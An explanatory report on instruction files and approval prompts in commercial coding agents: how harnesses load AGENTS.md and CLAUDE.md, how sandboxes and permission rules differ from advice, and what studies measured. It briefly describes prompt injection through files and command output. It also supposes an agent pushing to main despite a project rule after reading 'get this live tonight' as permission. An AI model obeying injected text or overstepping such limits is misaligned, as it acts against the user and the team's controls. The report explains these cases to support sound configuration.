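# Project instruction files and approval prompts in commercial coding agents

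## What a coding agent is and how it works on a project

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands to complete a programming task. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps. The main commercial products are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and GitHub Copilot, which this report covers as it works inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). All four change files and start programs themselves, whereas a plain chatbot prints code for the user to copy.

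People steer coding agents largely through instruction files and approval prompts. An instruction file is a text file in the project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the software passes to the model as guidance. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. The two act on different parts of the system.

### The model and the harness

The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. It processes text as tokens, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token usually stands for a short word or part of a longer one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can use at one time, including both input and output.

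The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. In everyday talk and some of the documentation, one name often covers both. For example, "the agent ran the tests" means that the model output a request to run a command and the harness ran it.

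The model acts through tool calls, which are requests for the harness to do something, such as run a command or edit a file. Bolin, who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model its input, and the model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the input and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window. The harness then replaces the long history with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

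### A failing test

For example, a developer might have the JavaScript code for a small web shop in a folder on a laptop. One of its tests fails. The test places an order with two-day delivery at 11:30 p.m. on the Saturday before the clocks go forward and expects a delivery date of Monday, but the code returns Tuesday. The developer opens Codex in that folder, keeps the default settings and types "fix the failing test".

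The request does not reach the model alone. The harness has already added other text to the input, including the project's instruction file. This project has an AGENTS.md, an open format that, according to its website, *AGENTS.md*, more than 60,000 open-source projects use. The sample file on the site has lines for installing dependencies, running tests and code style, much as a note to a new colleague would. The shop's file has a line giving the test command, `npm test`. (npm is the usual package manager for JavaScript: it downloads libraries and also runs a project's scripts.)

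The model's first tool call is `npm test`. The harness runs the command and adds the text it prints, called command output, to the model's input. The output contains the name of the failing test, the expected result (Monday), the actual result (Tuesday), and a line number in `delivery.js`. Nothing earlier in the model's input showed which file to look at.

The model's next call reads `delivery.js`. The function adds 48 hours to the order time, and on that one weekend, 48 hours after 11:30 p.m. on Saturday is 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday. The model requests an edit that replaces the sum with a call to a date-handling library, which counts calendar days, and then requests `npm test` again. The output now shows a different error because the library is missing from the project.

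Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes almost the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the suite, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the suite again. In the shop's case there is an additional step, as the model now requests `npm install` followed by the library's name.

Every action so far stayed inside the project folder, but an install has to reach the internet and brings code written by strangers into the project. Codex runs local commands in a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on which files and network addresses a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 the default sandbox blocks network access and lets commands write only within the active workspace, and Codex must get the user's approval for a command that needs the network. The harness therefore pauses and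 shows the developer an approval prompt.

If the developer approves, the harness runs the install and adds its output to the model's input, the model reruns the test, the test passes, and the model writes a short closing message. If the developer refuses, the install does not run and the model has to find another way, such as counting calendar days with JavaScript's built-in date functions. The developer asked for a working test and never mentioned a new dependency, so either answer is reasonable.

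Approval prompts vary by product. Anthropic's permissions page, in a copy from November 2026, shows the prompt that Claude Code displays for `npm test` when it is set to ask. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a question with up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands beginning `npm test`; yes, and switch to a mode in which a second model does the reviewing; and no. The second answer also saves a permission rule, a setting that allows, refuses or requires approval for actions matching a pattern, and the rule applies to future sessions in the same repository. According to Microsoft's undated guide *Your first agent session*, VS Code users can approve one exact command, every command with a given prefix, or all terminal commands, and can make the approval last for the session, for the project or permanently.

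### Where the commands run

The developer's experience would differ with other agents or with non-default Codex settings. In VS Code, terminal commands need approval by default, so the first prompt would come at `npm test`, well before the install. Claude Code's Manual mode also asks before running shell commands and editing files, but most sessions no longer start in that mode. According to Anthropic's glossary as of late November 2026, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 on. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions in place of the user, so the developer would probably see no prompt for the install unless a saved rule required one.

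Cursor's *Run Modes*, also as of late November 2026, recommends a mode that runs shell commands in a sandbox when possible. By default, that sandbox can reach a built-in list of addresses that includes the main npm registry, so an install that needs no other access can also run without an approval prompt.

All of these cases assume that the agent works on the developer's own machine. The files are there and the commands run there, but the model usually runs elsewhere. The Codex command-line program, for instance, sends its requests over the internet to a server that runs the model, as Bolin explains, and then carries out the resulting tool calls locally. Because the tool calls run locally, the agent can access anything the harness and sandbox allow on a computer that also holds the developer's other projects, passwords and email. Anthropic says that Claude Code in a terminal can run any command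 the user could.

All four makers also offer a remote version. Claude Code's cloud sessions run by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. They start from a fresh copy of the repository and do not read the personal settings on the user's machine. Codex cloud runs in OpenAI-managed containers, which are isolated environments with no access to the user's computer. Cursor's Cloud Agents each get a dedicated machine. Microsoft's guide describes Copilot in VS Code as acting on the user's machine, but GitHub also offers a separate Copilot agent that works in a cloud environment.

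Moving the work to a remote container changes the install step more than any other. Cursor's Cloud Agents never ask the user to approve an action. As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation says that Codex cloud splits a task into two phases. In the setup phase, the container can use the network to install the project's listed dependencies. In the second phase, the agent works offline unless the user has turned on internet access for that environment. The container holds any configured secrets, such as passwords, only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Under these defaults, the agent could not install the shop's missing library, so it would have to fix the date sum another way or report that it could not.

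### Advice, information and enforcement

Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md has one more line: "Do not install new packages without asking." This line works as advice. It goes into the model's input as text and makes the model less likely to request an install, but it doesn't stop the command if the model requests one anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". A user's request in the chat also shapes what the model attempts, but it doesn't change the permissions the harness applies.

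A project's instruction file can neither grant the agent access nor take it away. Even if a line in the file allowed the agent to install anything, Codex's default sandbox would still block the network, and the developer would still see the prompt.

Command output and project files such as `delivery.js` give the model information. The line containing "Tuesday", for example, only reports a state of affairs, and the model draws a conclusion from it. In a well-behaved project, information is all that files and output contribute. But they reach the model as text, just as the instruction file does, and that text can contain instructions. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that tries to make the agent follow someone other than its user. It might appear in a web page, an error message, or the documentation of a library the model is about to install. A competent programmer would ignore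 a stray order in an error message. A model often does the same, but this depends on how the model behaves, because the format of the input doesn't guarantee it.

Enforcement is whatever the harness or the operating system does regardless of what the model chooses. If the developer saves a rule that refuses `npm install`, the harness rejects the call even if the model has misread AGENTS.md or been influenced by an injected instruction. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces permission rules and the model does not. It advises organisations that manage many developers' machines to put command bans in the permission settings and keep CLAUDE.md for behavioural guidance. Even a CLAUDE.md that an administrator installs on every computer, and that individual developers cannot exclude, is still guidance.

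The two kinds of file can be in the same repository, which is probably why people confuse them. A project may contain a CLAUDE.md with the sentence "never push directly to main" and, in a neighbouring folder, a settings file with a rule that refuses `git push`, the command that sends changes to a shared server. The sentence works only if the model follows it, while the harness enforces the rule. However, Claude Code compares the rule with the wording of the command, and according to Anthropic, a push with an extra option between `git` and `push` does not match. The wording also doesn't show everything a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has registered under that name, and the script may start other programs.

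A sandbox restricts a command however it is worded, because the limits apply to the running process and every process it starts. But sandboxes do not always cover all of an agent's tools. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, the sandbox confines only shell commands, and permission rules govern the built-in tools for reading and editing files. In Codex, the sandbox covers OpenAI's shell tool but not tools the user connects from other providers. Slides from UT Austin summarize the sandbox's role as "What can it touch?" and the role of approvals as "When must it ask?"

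A single setting can also be both described to the model and enforced separately by software. Codex's input to the model includes a message that describes the sandbox and explains when to request permission. The model can misunderstand this message, but the sandbox does not depend on it. If the model wrongly believed it had network access and requested the install, the command would still fail or go to the developer for approval.

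An approval prompt works in a similar way. If the developer refuses the install, the harness does not run it. Claude Code lets the developer attach a comment to the refusal, such as "use the built-in date functions", and passes it to the model as the reason. The comment is advice, which the model may follow well or badly.

Products that hand approvals to a second model are harder to classify, because the model reaches its verdict by reading text, but the verdict is binding. A blocked call does not run unless someone or something overrides it. In Cursor, `permissions.json` accepts plain-English sentences that steer the reviewing model, such as a request that every command for Amazon's cloud service go through approval first, while `sandbox.json` lists the network domains and folders that sandboxed commands can reach. Cursor warns that the reviewing model can allow a call the user would have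 blocked or block one the user would have allowed.

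## How instruction files reach the model

The shop's AGENTS.md reached the model because Codex looks for a file of that name when it starts. Other agents look for other names or in other folders, so two agents can receive different instructions from the same project.

### From one file per product to a shared format

At first, each maker's agent read its own instruction files. Claude Code read `CLAUDE.md`, GitHub Copilot read `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, Google's Gemini CLI read `GEMINI.md`, and Cursor read rule files in `.cursor/rules`. According to *Agent Instruction Files* (2026), teams that used several agents ended up copying the same guidance into half a dozen files. When the test command changed, they had to update every copy.

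OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025 as a common replacement, although the format's website, *AGENTS.md*, also credits Cursor, Google and the coding-agent makers Amp and Factory. The file is ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) with no required fields. In late 2025 OpenAI transferred the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The foundation also took in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block.

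GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* records that its cloud agent gained support for AGENTS.md in the month of the release. Anthropic took a year longer, adding support in version 2.1.277 of Claude Code on 18 September 2026, according to an announcement quoted in *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026). A GitHub user, DylanLIiii, had asked for it in *Feature Request* because other makers were settling on AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one product. The change made older advice out of date, including *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* (Galstian, 2026), which had correctly told readers ten days earlier that Claude Code ignored the file.

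The first versions of Claude Code's AGENTS.md support did not work for everyone. In *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, Szypowicz (2026) put a codeword in an AGENTS.md file, with no other files in the folder, and asked Claude Code for the word. With telemetry (the usage data a program sends its maker) switched off, Claude Code skipped the file without a warning, because the feature needed a setting from a remote server. Anthropic says the problem affected some sessions before version 2.1.281.

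Van der Lee (2026) notes in *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow* that Cursor now reads AGENTS.md too. The table lists the main files for each product and the date of the evidence.

| Product | Instruction files in the project | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | AGENTS.md, or AGENTS.override.md in its place; other names if the user lists them | Undated documentation |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md and `.claude/rules/`; by default, AGENTS.md only if the project has no CLAUDE.md | Late 2026 |
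| Cursor | AGENTS.md and `.cursor/rules/` | May and October 2026 |
| Copilot's cloud agent | AGENTS.md, `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `.github/instructions/`, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md | August 2025 |

Coding tools that support the same instruction file name may still handle the file differently. The code editor Zed, for example, uses only the first file it finds from an ordered list of names. Galstian describes a repository where Zed uses an old `.cursorrules` file because it comes earlier on the list, and skips the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md that the team maintains.

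### Where Codex looks

Codex gathers its instructions once, at the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it first checks the user's settings folder, `~/.codex`, for a file that applies to every project. It then finds the project root, usually the top folder of the Git repository, and checks each folder from there down to the one where the user started Codex. It does not load files from folders further down.

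Codex takes at most one file from each folder. It prefers AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any other filenames listed in the user's settings, such as TEAM_GUIDE.md. It skips empty files. It then joins the texts with blank lines between them, putting the global file first and the file nearest the starting folder last.

"Override" has two meanings here. An AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, and the model never receives the replaced text. A file in a subfolder leaves the root file in place, so the model receives both. OpenAI says the nearer file overrides earlier guidance because it appears later in the combined text.

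By default, Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 English words. Codex starts at the root, so a very long root file can use up the limit before Codex reaches the subfolder's file, even though the subfolder's file is meant to take precedence. The user can raise the limit or move instructions from the root file into the folders they apply to.

### Where Claude Code looks

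Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the folder where the user launched it and from every folder above, up to the top of the file system, whereas Codex starts at the project root. A CLAUDE.md in a folder that holds several projects therefore applies to all of them. In a large repository, Claude Code can also load another team's instructions, which the user can exclude with the `claudeMdExcludes` setting.

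The harness puts the instructions with the broadest scope first. An organisation's centrally installed file comes first, then the user's personal file in `~/.claude`, then the project's files from the top folder down. Within one folder, CLAUDE.local.md comes after CLAUDE.md. It is meant for private project notes that the user keeps out of the shared repository.

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder of the starting folder only when the model reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder. In September 2026, the pseudonymous blogger rulestack tested this by putting a codeword in each of six CLAUDE.md files, as described in *Six CLAUDE.md files, six codewords*. Three files loaded at launch, two loaded after the model had read a file, and the sixth loaded only with an environment variable, a setting that the user passes to a program when starting it. These results fit Anthropic's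 description, which includes such a variable for CLAUDE.md files in extra folders outside the starting folder.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the starting folder or any folder above it. The user's personal CLAUDE.md and the organisation's file do not affect this check. If a project relies on AGENTS.md and a developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes, Claude Code stops reading the team's instructions on that developer's machine. A setting makes Claude Code read both kinds of file.

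A CLAUDE.md can also import other files. A line such as `@AGENTS.md` inserts that file's full text, and the imported file can import others, up to four steps deep. Before September 2026 this was the usual way to share one AGENTS.md between Claude Code and other agents, and Anthropic still recommends it for projects with extra instructions for Claude alone. If a project's file imports something from outside the working folder, Claude Code first asks the user to approve the import, because someone else may have written the import line.

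The size limits depend on when the file loads. At launch, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md of up to 4 MiB in full and skips a larger one entirely. This limit is too high to be a practical guide to length, since 4 MiB of English is about a million tokens and would fill even the largest context windows that Anthropic mentions. From version 2.1.309 on, files that load later are limited to 40,000 characters each for a model with a 200,000-token window, and 150,000 for most recent models with a million-token window. If one of these later files is longer, the model receives the beginning and a note with an instruction to read the rest, which it may not do.

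### Rules tied to file paths

Nested instruction files apply by folder, which is awkward for guidance about test files, for example, since these may be spread across many folders. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot therefore also accept small rule files that apply to files whose paths match a pattern.

Claude Code keeps these files in `.claude/rules/`. A short header can limit a rule to a pattern such as `src/api/**/*.ts`, which matches every TypeScript file under `src/api`. The rule then loads when the model opens or edits a matching file. A rule with no pattern loads at launch, like an ordinary CLAUDE.md. If the header contains a typing error, Claude Code ignores the header and loads the rule for every session.

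Cursor keeps rules in `.cursor/rules/`, in files ending in `.mdc`, and Copilot keeps them in `.github/instructions/`, in files ending in `.instructions.md`. Since 2025, both formats have let the author limit a rule to certain files by putting a path pattern in the header. The products use different folders, file endings and headers, so a team cannot simply copy a rule from one to another. AGENTS.md has no path patterns, so an author can narrow an instruction only by adding another AGENTS.md file in a different folder or by stating the limit in the text.

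### Two files that disagree

Suppose the web shop now has a separate Python service in the folder `services/api`. The AGENTS.md in the root still has the line "Run tests with `npm test`". The team has added a second AGENTS.md in `services/api` with the line "Run tests with `pytest tests/`" (pytest is a common test program for Python). There is no CLAUDE.md. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in the Python code.

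| Product | Started in the project root | Started in `services/api` |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Root file only | Root file, then the API file |
| Claude Code | Root file at launch; the API file once the model opens a file in `services/api` | Root file, then the API file, both at launch |

When the developer starts Codex in the root, the model gets only one test command, `npm test`, which is the wrong one for this job. The model might fix the Python code, run `npm test`, see the JavaScript tests pass and report success. It might also notice the Python tests or find the second instruction file while exploring the folder. According to *AGENTS.md*, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence in a conflict, but that rule cannot apply here because the harness does not add the closest file to the input. If the developer starts Codex in `services/api` instead, the model gets both commands,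 with the pytest command last.

When Claude Code is started in the root, it begins with the same single command, `npm test`. When the model opens a Python file in `services/api`, the harness adds the second AGENTS.md, and from then on both commands are in the input. A model that runs the tests before opening any file, as the agent did with the failing delivery test, would run `npm test` first because the pytest command would not be in its input yet.

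Copilot's cloud agent works on a whole repository, so the developer does not choose a starting folder. GitHub says that nested AGENTS.md files apply to specific parts of a project, which should make pytest the command for this task. Cursor helped write the format and its closest-file rule, so the API file should take precedence there too. Neither outcome is certain. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, Kearns (2026) warns that agents find and combine nested files in different ways and advises teams to test the agents they use.

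Mixing file names can also cause an agent to miss instructions unexpectedly. If someone adds a CLAUDE.md to the shop's root directory, Claude Code by default stops reading both the AGENTS.md beside it and the one in `services/api`. If the team puts the pytest line in an AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads it but Claude Code does not.

When two conflicting instructions are both in the input, OpenAI's and Anthropic's harnesses leave the model to choose between them. OpenAI expects the later text to prevail, while Anthropic warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". An earlier version of the same Anthropic page gave project rules priority over a user's personal rules because project rules load later. The current version keeps the loading order but says that Claude may follow either.

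A folder's instruction file can avoid most of the problem by naming the command it replaces. OpenAI's sample file for a payments folder does this with the line "Use `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`", which doesn't contradict the root file when the model receives both. For a project much like the shop, Kearns instead suggests a single root file with one heading for the API and its pytest command and another for the web code. This also works for a Codex session that starts in the root.

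### The position of the text in the input

The harness sends the model a list of messages, and each has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists four roles for Codex in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. (The developer role has nothing to do with the shop's developer. Codex uses it for instructions from the harness and from the user's settings.)

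In Codex, the model first receives the system message, the tool descriptions and OpenAI's basic instructions. Codex then adds a developer message about the sandbox and permissions, followed by a user message with the joined text of the instruction files. Another user message gives the current folder, and the person's request comes last. The line about `npm test` and the request "fix the failing test" therefore both have the user role. Claude Code works similarly, and Anthropic says the text of CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt, which contains Anthropic's own opening instructions to the model.

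Those opening instructions can conflict with the project's file. For example, Claude Code has built-in guidance on writing commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the shared code). If a team's conventions differ, the model may mix the two, and Anthropic suggests turning off the built-in guidance. Users can also add text to the system prompt itself with a launch option, though Anthropic considers this better suited to scripts than to everyday sessions.

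The file and the typed request have the same role, so the role cannot settle a conflict between them. The format's convention is that an explicit request in the chat overrides everything in the files. Whether the model follows this convention depends on its training, because the harness does not check. The shared role also means that a file written by a stranger has the same standing as the user's own words, which matters when a project contains hostile text.

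Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md has the line "Never push to main". Main is the branch, or line of development, that the whole team shares. In an ordinary session, the model has this line in its input before its first action and will probably put its changes on a separate branch. It might still request a push to main because the developer typed "get this live tonight" and the model took that as permission, or because the line was in a subfolder's file that had not loaded yet. The line is only advice, so stopping the push requires something outside the file, such as a permission rule or a setting on the Git server.

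In a long session, compaction can drop instructions from the input. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project root's CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders and rules with a path pattern return only when the model next touches a matching file. Instructions that the user gave only in the chat may be lost, so Anthropic advises moving lasting instructions into CLAUDE.md.

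### Notes that the agent writes for itself

People write CLAUDE.md files, but Claude Code also lets the model keep its own notes between sessions. Anthropic calls this auto memory, and it is on by default in local sessions. The model saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions that aren't evident from the code, and pointers to outside sources such as a bug tracker. It is supposed to leave out anything it can work out from the code or that is already in CLAUDE.md.

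Each repository gets a folder of notes on the user's machine. An index file, MEMORY.md, has one line per note. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is shorter, at the start of every conversation. The notes are in separate files that the model opens when it needs them. If the index grows past the limit, the harness sends the model an error with an instruction to shorten it.

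There is little evidence on how well this works. In *Does a line in auto memory steer the next session like CLAUDE.md*, rulestack tested whether the model would apply a stored one-line fact in a fresh session. The model applied it at the first attempt in three of four runs when the fact was in auto memory, four of four when it was in CLAUDE.md, and none of four when it was in neither. Four runs are too few to show a difference between auto memory and CLAUDE.md, but the results suggest that auto memory notes reach the model and affect what it does.

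A more practical worry is that the model may save few notes. *Auto memory on 21 projects* (rulestack) reports that one user's memory was empty for 17 of 21 projects, and that the model had saved the same fix separately in three repositories. This repetition occurs because Claude Code keeps separate notes for each repository. It also does not share notes between machines, so a colleague who works on the shop from another laptop starts without them.

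OpenAI's *Customization* recommends a more public form of memory for Codex. When the agent makes a wrong assumption, the user corrects it and asks it to add the correction to AGENTS.md. On GitHub, a reviewer can make the same request in a pull request comment. Teammates can then read, object to or delete the new line as they would any other change to the repository, and it applies to everyone who uses the file. Claude Code can also update its shared file, but the user has to name it, as in "add this to CLAUDE.md". A request such as "Remember that the API tests need pytest" creates a private note instead. These notes are plain text, and users can read, edit and delete them through the `/memory` command.

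### What the makers advise people to write

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise keeping these files short. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines for each CLAUDE.md, because longer files take up more of the context window and the model follows them less reliably. Moving part of a long file into a rule with a path pattern helps, because most sessions will never load that part. Splitting the file into imports does not help, because the imported text loads along with the rest. OpenAI tells users to start with only the instructions that matter and to put guidance in the closest folder where it applies. Van der Lee adds that the user pays for every line in every session.

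Anthropic asks for instructions concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly". Kearns offers a useful test for each line: whether knowing it would change what the agent does. Most agents can see for themselves that a project uses TypeScript, but they need to be told when an obvious command is wrong. For example, an experienced Go programmer could easily run the usual `go build` in Kubo, a project written in Go. That command leaves out settings the program needs, so Kubo's AGENTS.md directs agents to `make build`.

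Much of the remaining advice concerns upkeep. Kearns points out that an old warning about a folder that has since moved is worse than no warning. Two copies of the same guidance can also become inconsistent, which VS Code's repository avoids with a small AGENTS.md that refers agents to its existing Copilot instructions. Instructions can also remain in use after the model they were written for has been replaced. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* recommends reviewing AGENTS.md to remove bloat. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for instructions aimed at older models, references to missing files and contradictions between files. It proposes edits and waits for the user to accept them.

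Sarajčić objects to giving every agent the same file. An agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it have different jobs, and a reviewer that receives the builder's instructions may also take on the builder's assumptions. This objection has become more relevant since July 2026, when Codex began using rules in AGENTS.md for code review as well (Srikanth, 2026, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*). Sharing a rule such as "keep customer data out of logs" is useful because the writer and the reviewer both need it. The objection is valid for guidance on how to carry out a task, and nested files do not help because they divide instructions by folder, not by job. Claude Code partly avoids this problem because some of its subagents, which are helper sessions with a task of their own, start without the project's instructions.

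## What instruction files change in an agent's work

In their advice on instruction files, the makers assume that the files change what an agent does. Researchers began to test this in 2026. In their experiments, agents followed many of the instructions, but the files had little measurable effect on how many tasks the agents solved. Results differ on whether a file makes the work faster or slower.

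### What developers write

In late 2025, only 466 of 10,000 mature, popular repositories (5%) had at least one instruction file, according to *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025). A year later, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most GitHub stars. The two samples differ, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth.

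*Agent READMEs* by Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) has the most careful description of what instruction files contain. They collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories that already used coding agents, and sorted a sample of 332 by hand. The table gives the share of files with at least one instruction on each subject.

| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Code style and other implementation details | 70.8% |
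| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, including the use of Git | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

Zarzycki's later survey had similar results. Of the projects with instructions, 74.4% have rules about code conventions, 72.6% about building and delivery, and 67.3% about the agent's workflow. The most common specific subject is checking the work before declaring it done, at 49.7%. Zarzycki used language models to label the statements, and the subject labels are rough. In a sample of 60 statements, the models agreed with a human reviewer about the broad subject of only 43–50%.

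Most projects include prohibitions, but these make up only 15.8% of a project's directives on average. About three-quarters of directives come without a reason. The files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical change to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while typical deletions were under 15 words for every product. Median lengths in their 2025 sample ranged from 336 words for AGENTS.md to 535 for Copilot's file. Zarzycki found a median of 818 words, but counted a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together.

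### How often security comes up

Security is a minor subject in all the counts. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found 6 main headings about security and 50 about conventions in their AGENTS.md files. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) cites a study of 12,110 Cursor rule files in which about 4.4% of the classified instructions concerned security. This is compatible with the 14.8% in *Agent READMEs*, which is a share of files rather than instructions.

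None of these figures measures how often developers set limits on the agent itself. The security category in *Agent READMEs* covers the security of the software being developed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues give the example of a project's explanation of which users can reach which services. A line such as "never push directly to main" would probably count as development process, since that category includes Git. Zarzycki found rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3% of projects, but that group covers much more than safety.

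Yan takes the security rules in CLAUDE.md files and examines whether Claude Code could enforce each one through a permission rule, a sandbox setting or another built-in control.

### Success rates

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, first published in February 2026, reports the largest experiment on whether instruction files help. The researchers gave each agent a coding task and a copy of the repository, and counted the task as solved if the finished code passed all the tests. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of GitHub issues from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so the researchers built a second collection, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did.

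The agents attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model generated using the agent's recommended setup command. They also attempted every CTXBENCH task with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with averages calculated from the four rows.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
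|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered the average by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by about two points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the files had no effect, so chance could easily explain all three results.

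Agents did better with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues give the difference as 7%, which is probably a relative figure, since their separate averages are 62.0% and 57.8%, only 4.2 percentage points apart. One p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05, among four comparisons, is fairly weak evidence.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) summarises this study as showing that instruction files tend to reduce success. The study's revised text doesn't support that claim. It is consistent with a small benefit from developers' files, and with either a small benefit or a small harm from generated ones.

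### What the agents did differently

The files made the work more expensive. Generated files raised the average cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. Developers' files raised the four agents' combined cost by a little under a fifth. Adding a developers' file raised the average cost of a CTXBENCH task from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2, but only from $0.18 to $0.19 for GPT-5.1 mini.

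Records of the agents' tool calls show that they acted on the instruction files, so ignored instructions don't explain why success rates barely moved. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise.

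Agents with an instruction file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. On CTXBENCH, GPT-5.2 generated about 20% more reasoning tokens (text in which the model works out what to do) when it had developers' instruction files. This extra work explains much of the cost, but it didn't lead to many more correct solutions.

Repository overviews were particularly disappointing. Nearly all the instruction files generated by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 contained one. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the overviews did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer. It often searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its input.

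One reason may be that the overview repeats what the agent can read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the README and other documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. (The researchers left Claude Code out of this test to save money.) A generated file may therefore help in a project with no documentation. For other projects, the researchers recommend a human-written file with only instructions that the README lacks.

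The success score also leaves out much of what people use these files for. If the web shop's AGENTS.md specifies a commit format, following it doesn't affect whether the tests pass. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the files help a team keep its code consistent. All the tasks were in Python, which models handle well, and the files might matter more for unusual languages and tools.

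### Time and tokens

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that Codex worked faster with an AGENTS.md file. They had Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories with and without each project's file. With the file, mean time fell from 163 to 130 seconds. The median also fell, from 99 to 70 seconds, so a few extreme runs cannot account for the whole difference.

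With an instruction file, the mean number of output tokens (those the model generates) fell by 20%, from 5,745 to 4,591, and the median fell by 17%. Lulla and colleagues think the file mainly prevented a small number of runs with very high token use. The number of input tokens did not change significantly.

The study did not test whether the code was correct. A review of 50 results confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt at the task, but an agent can also finish sooner by doing a worse job. The study supports a claim about speed on small changes, since no pull request changed more than 100 lines or five files. It also covers only projects whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions.

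### A smaller study of two agents

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (July 2026) tried to explain the disagreement by measuring both correctness and effort. Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in the input, and a set of topic files the agent could open when needed. This produced 288 usable runs.

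| Agent | No guidance | Full AGENTS.md | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

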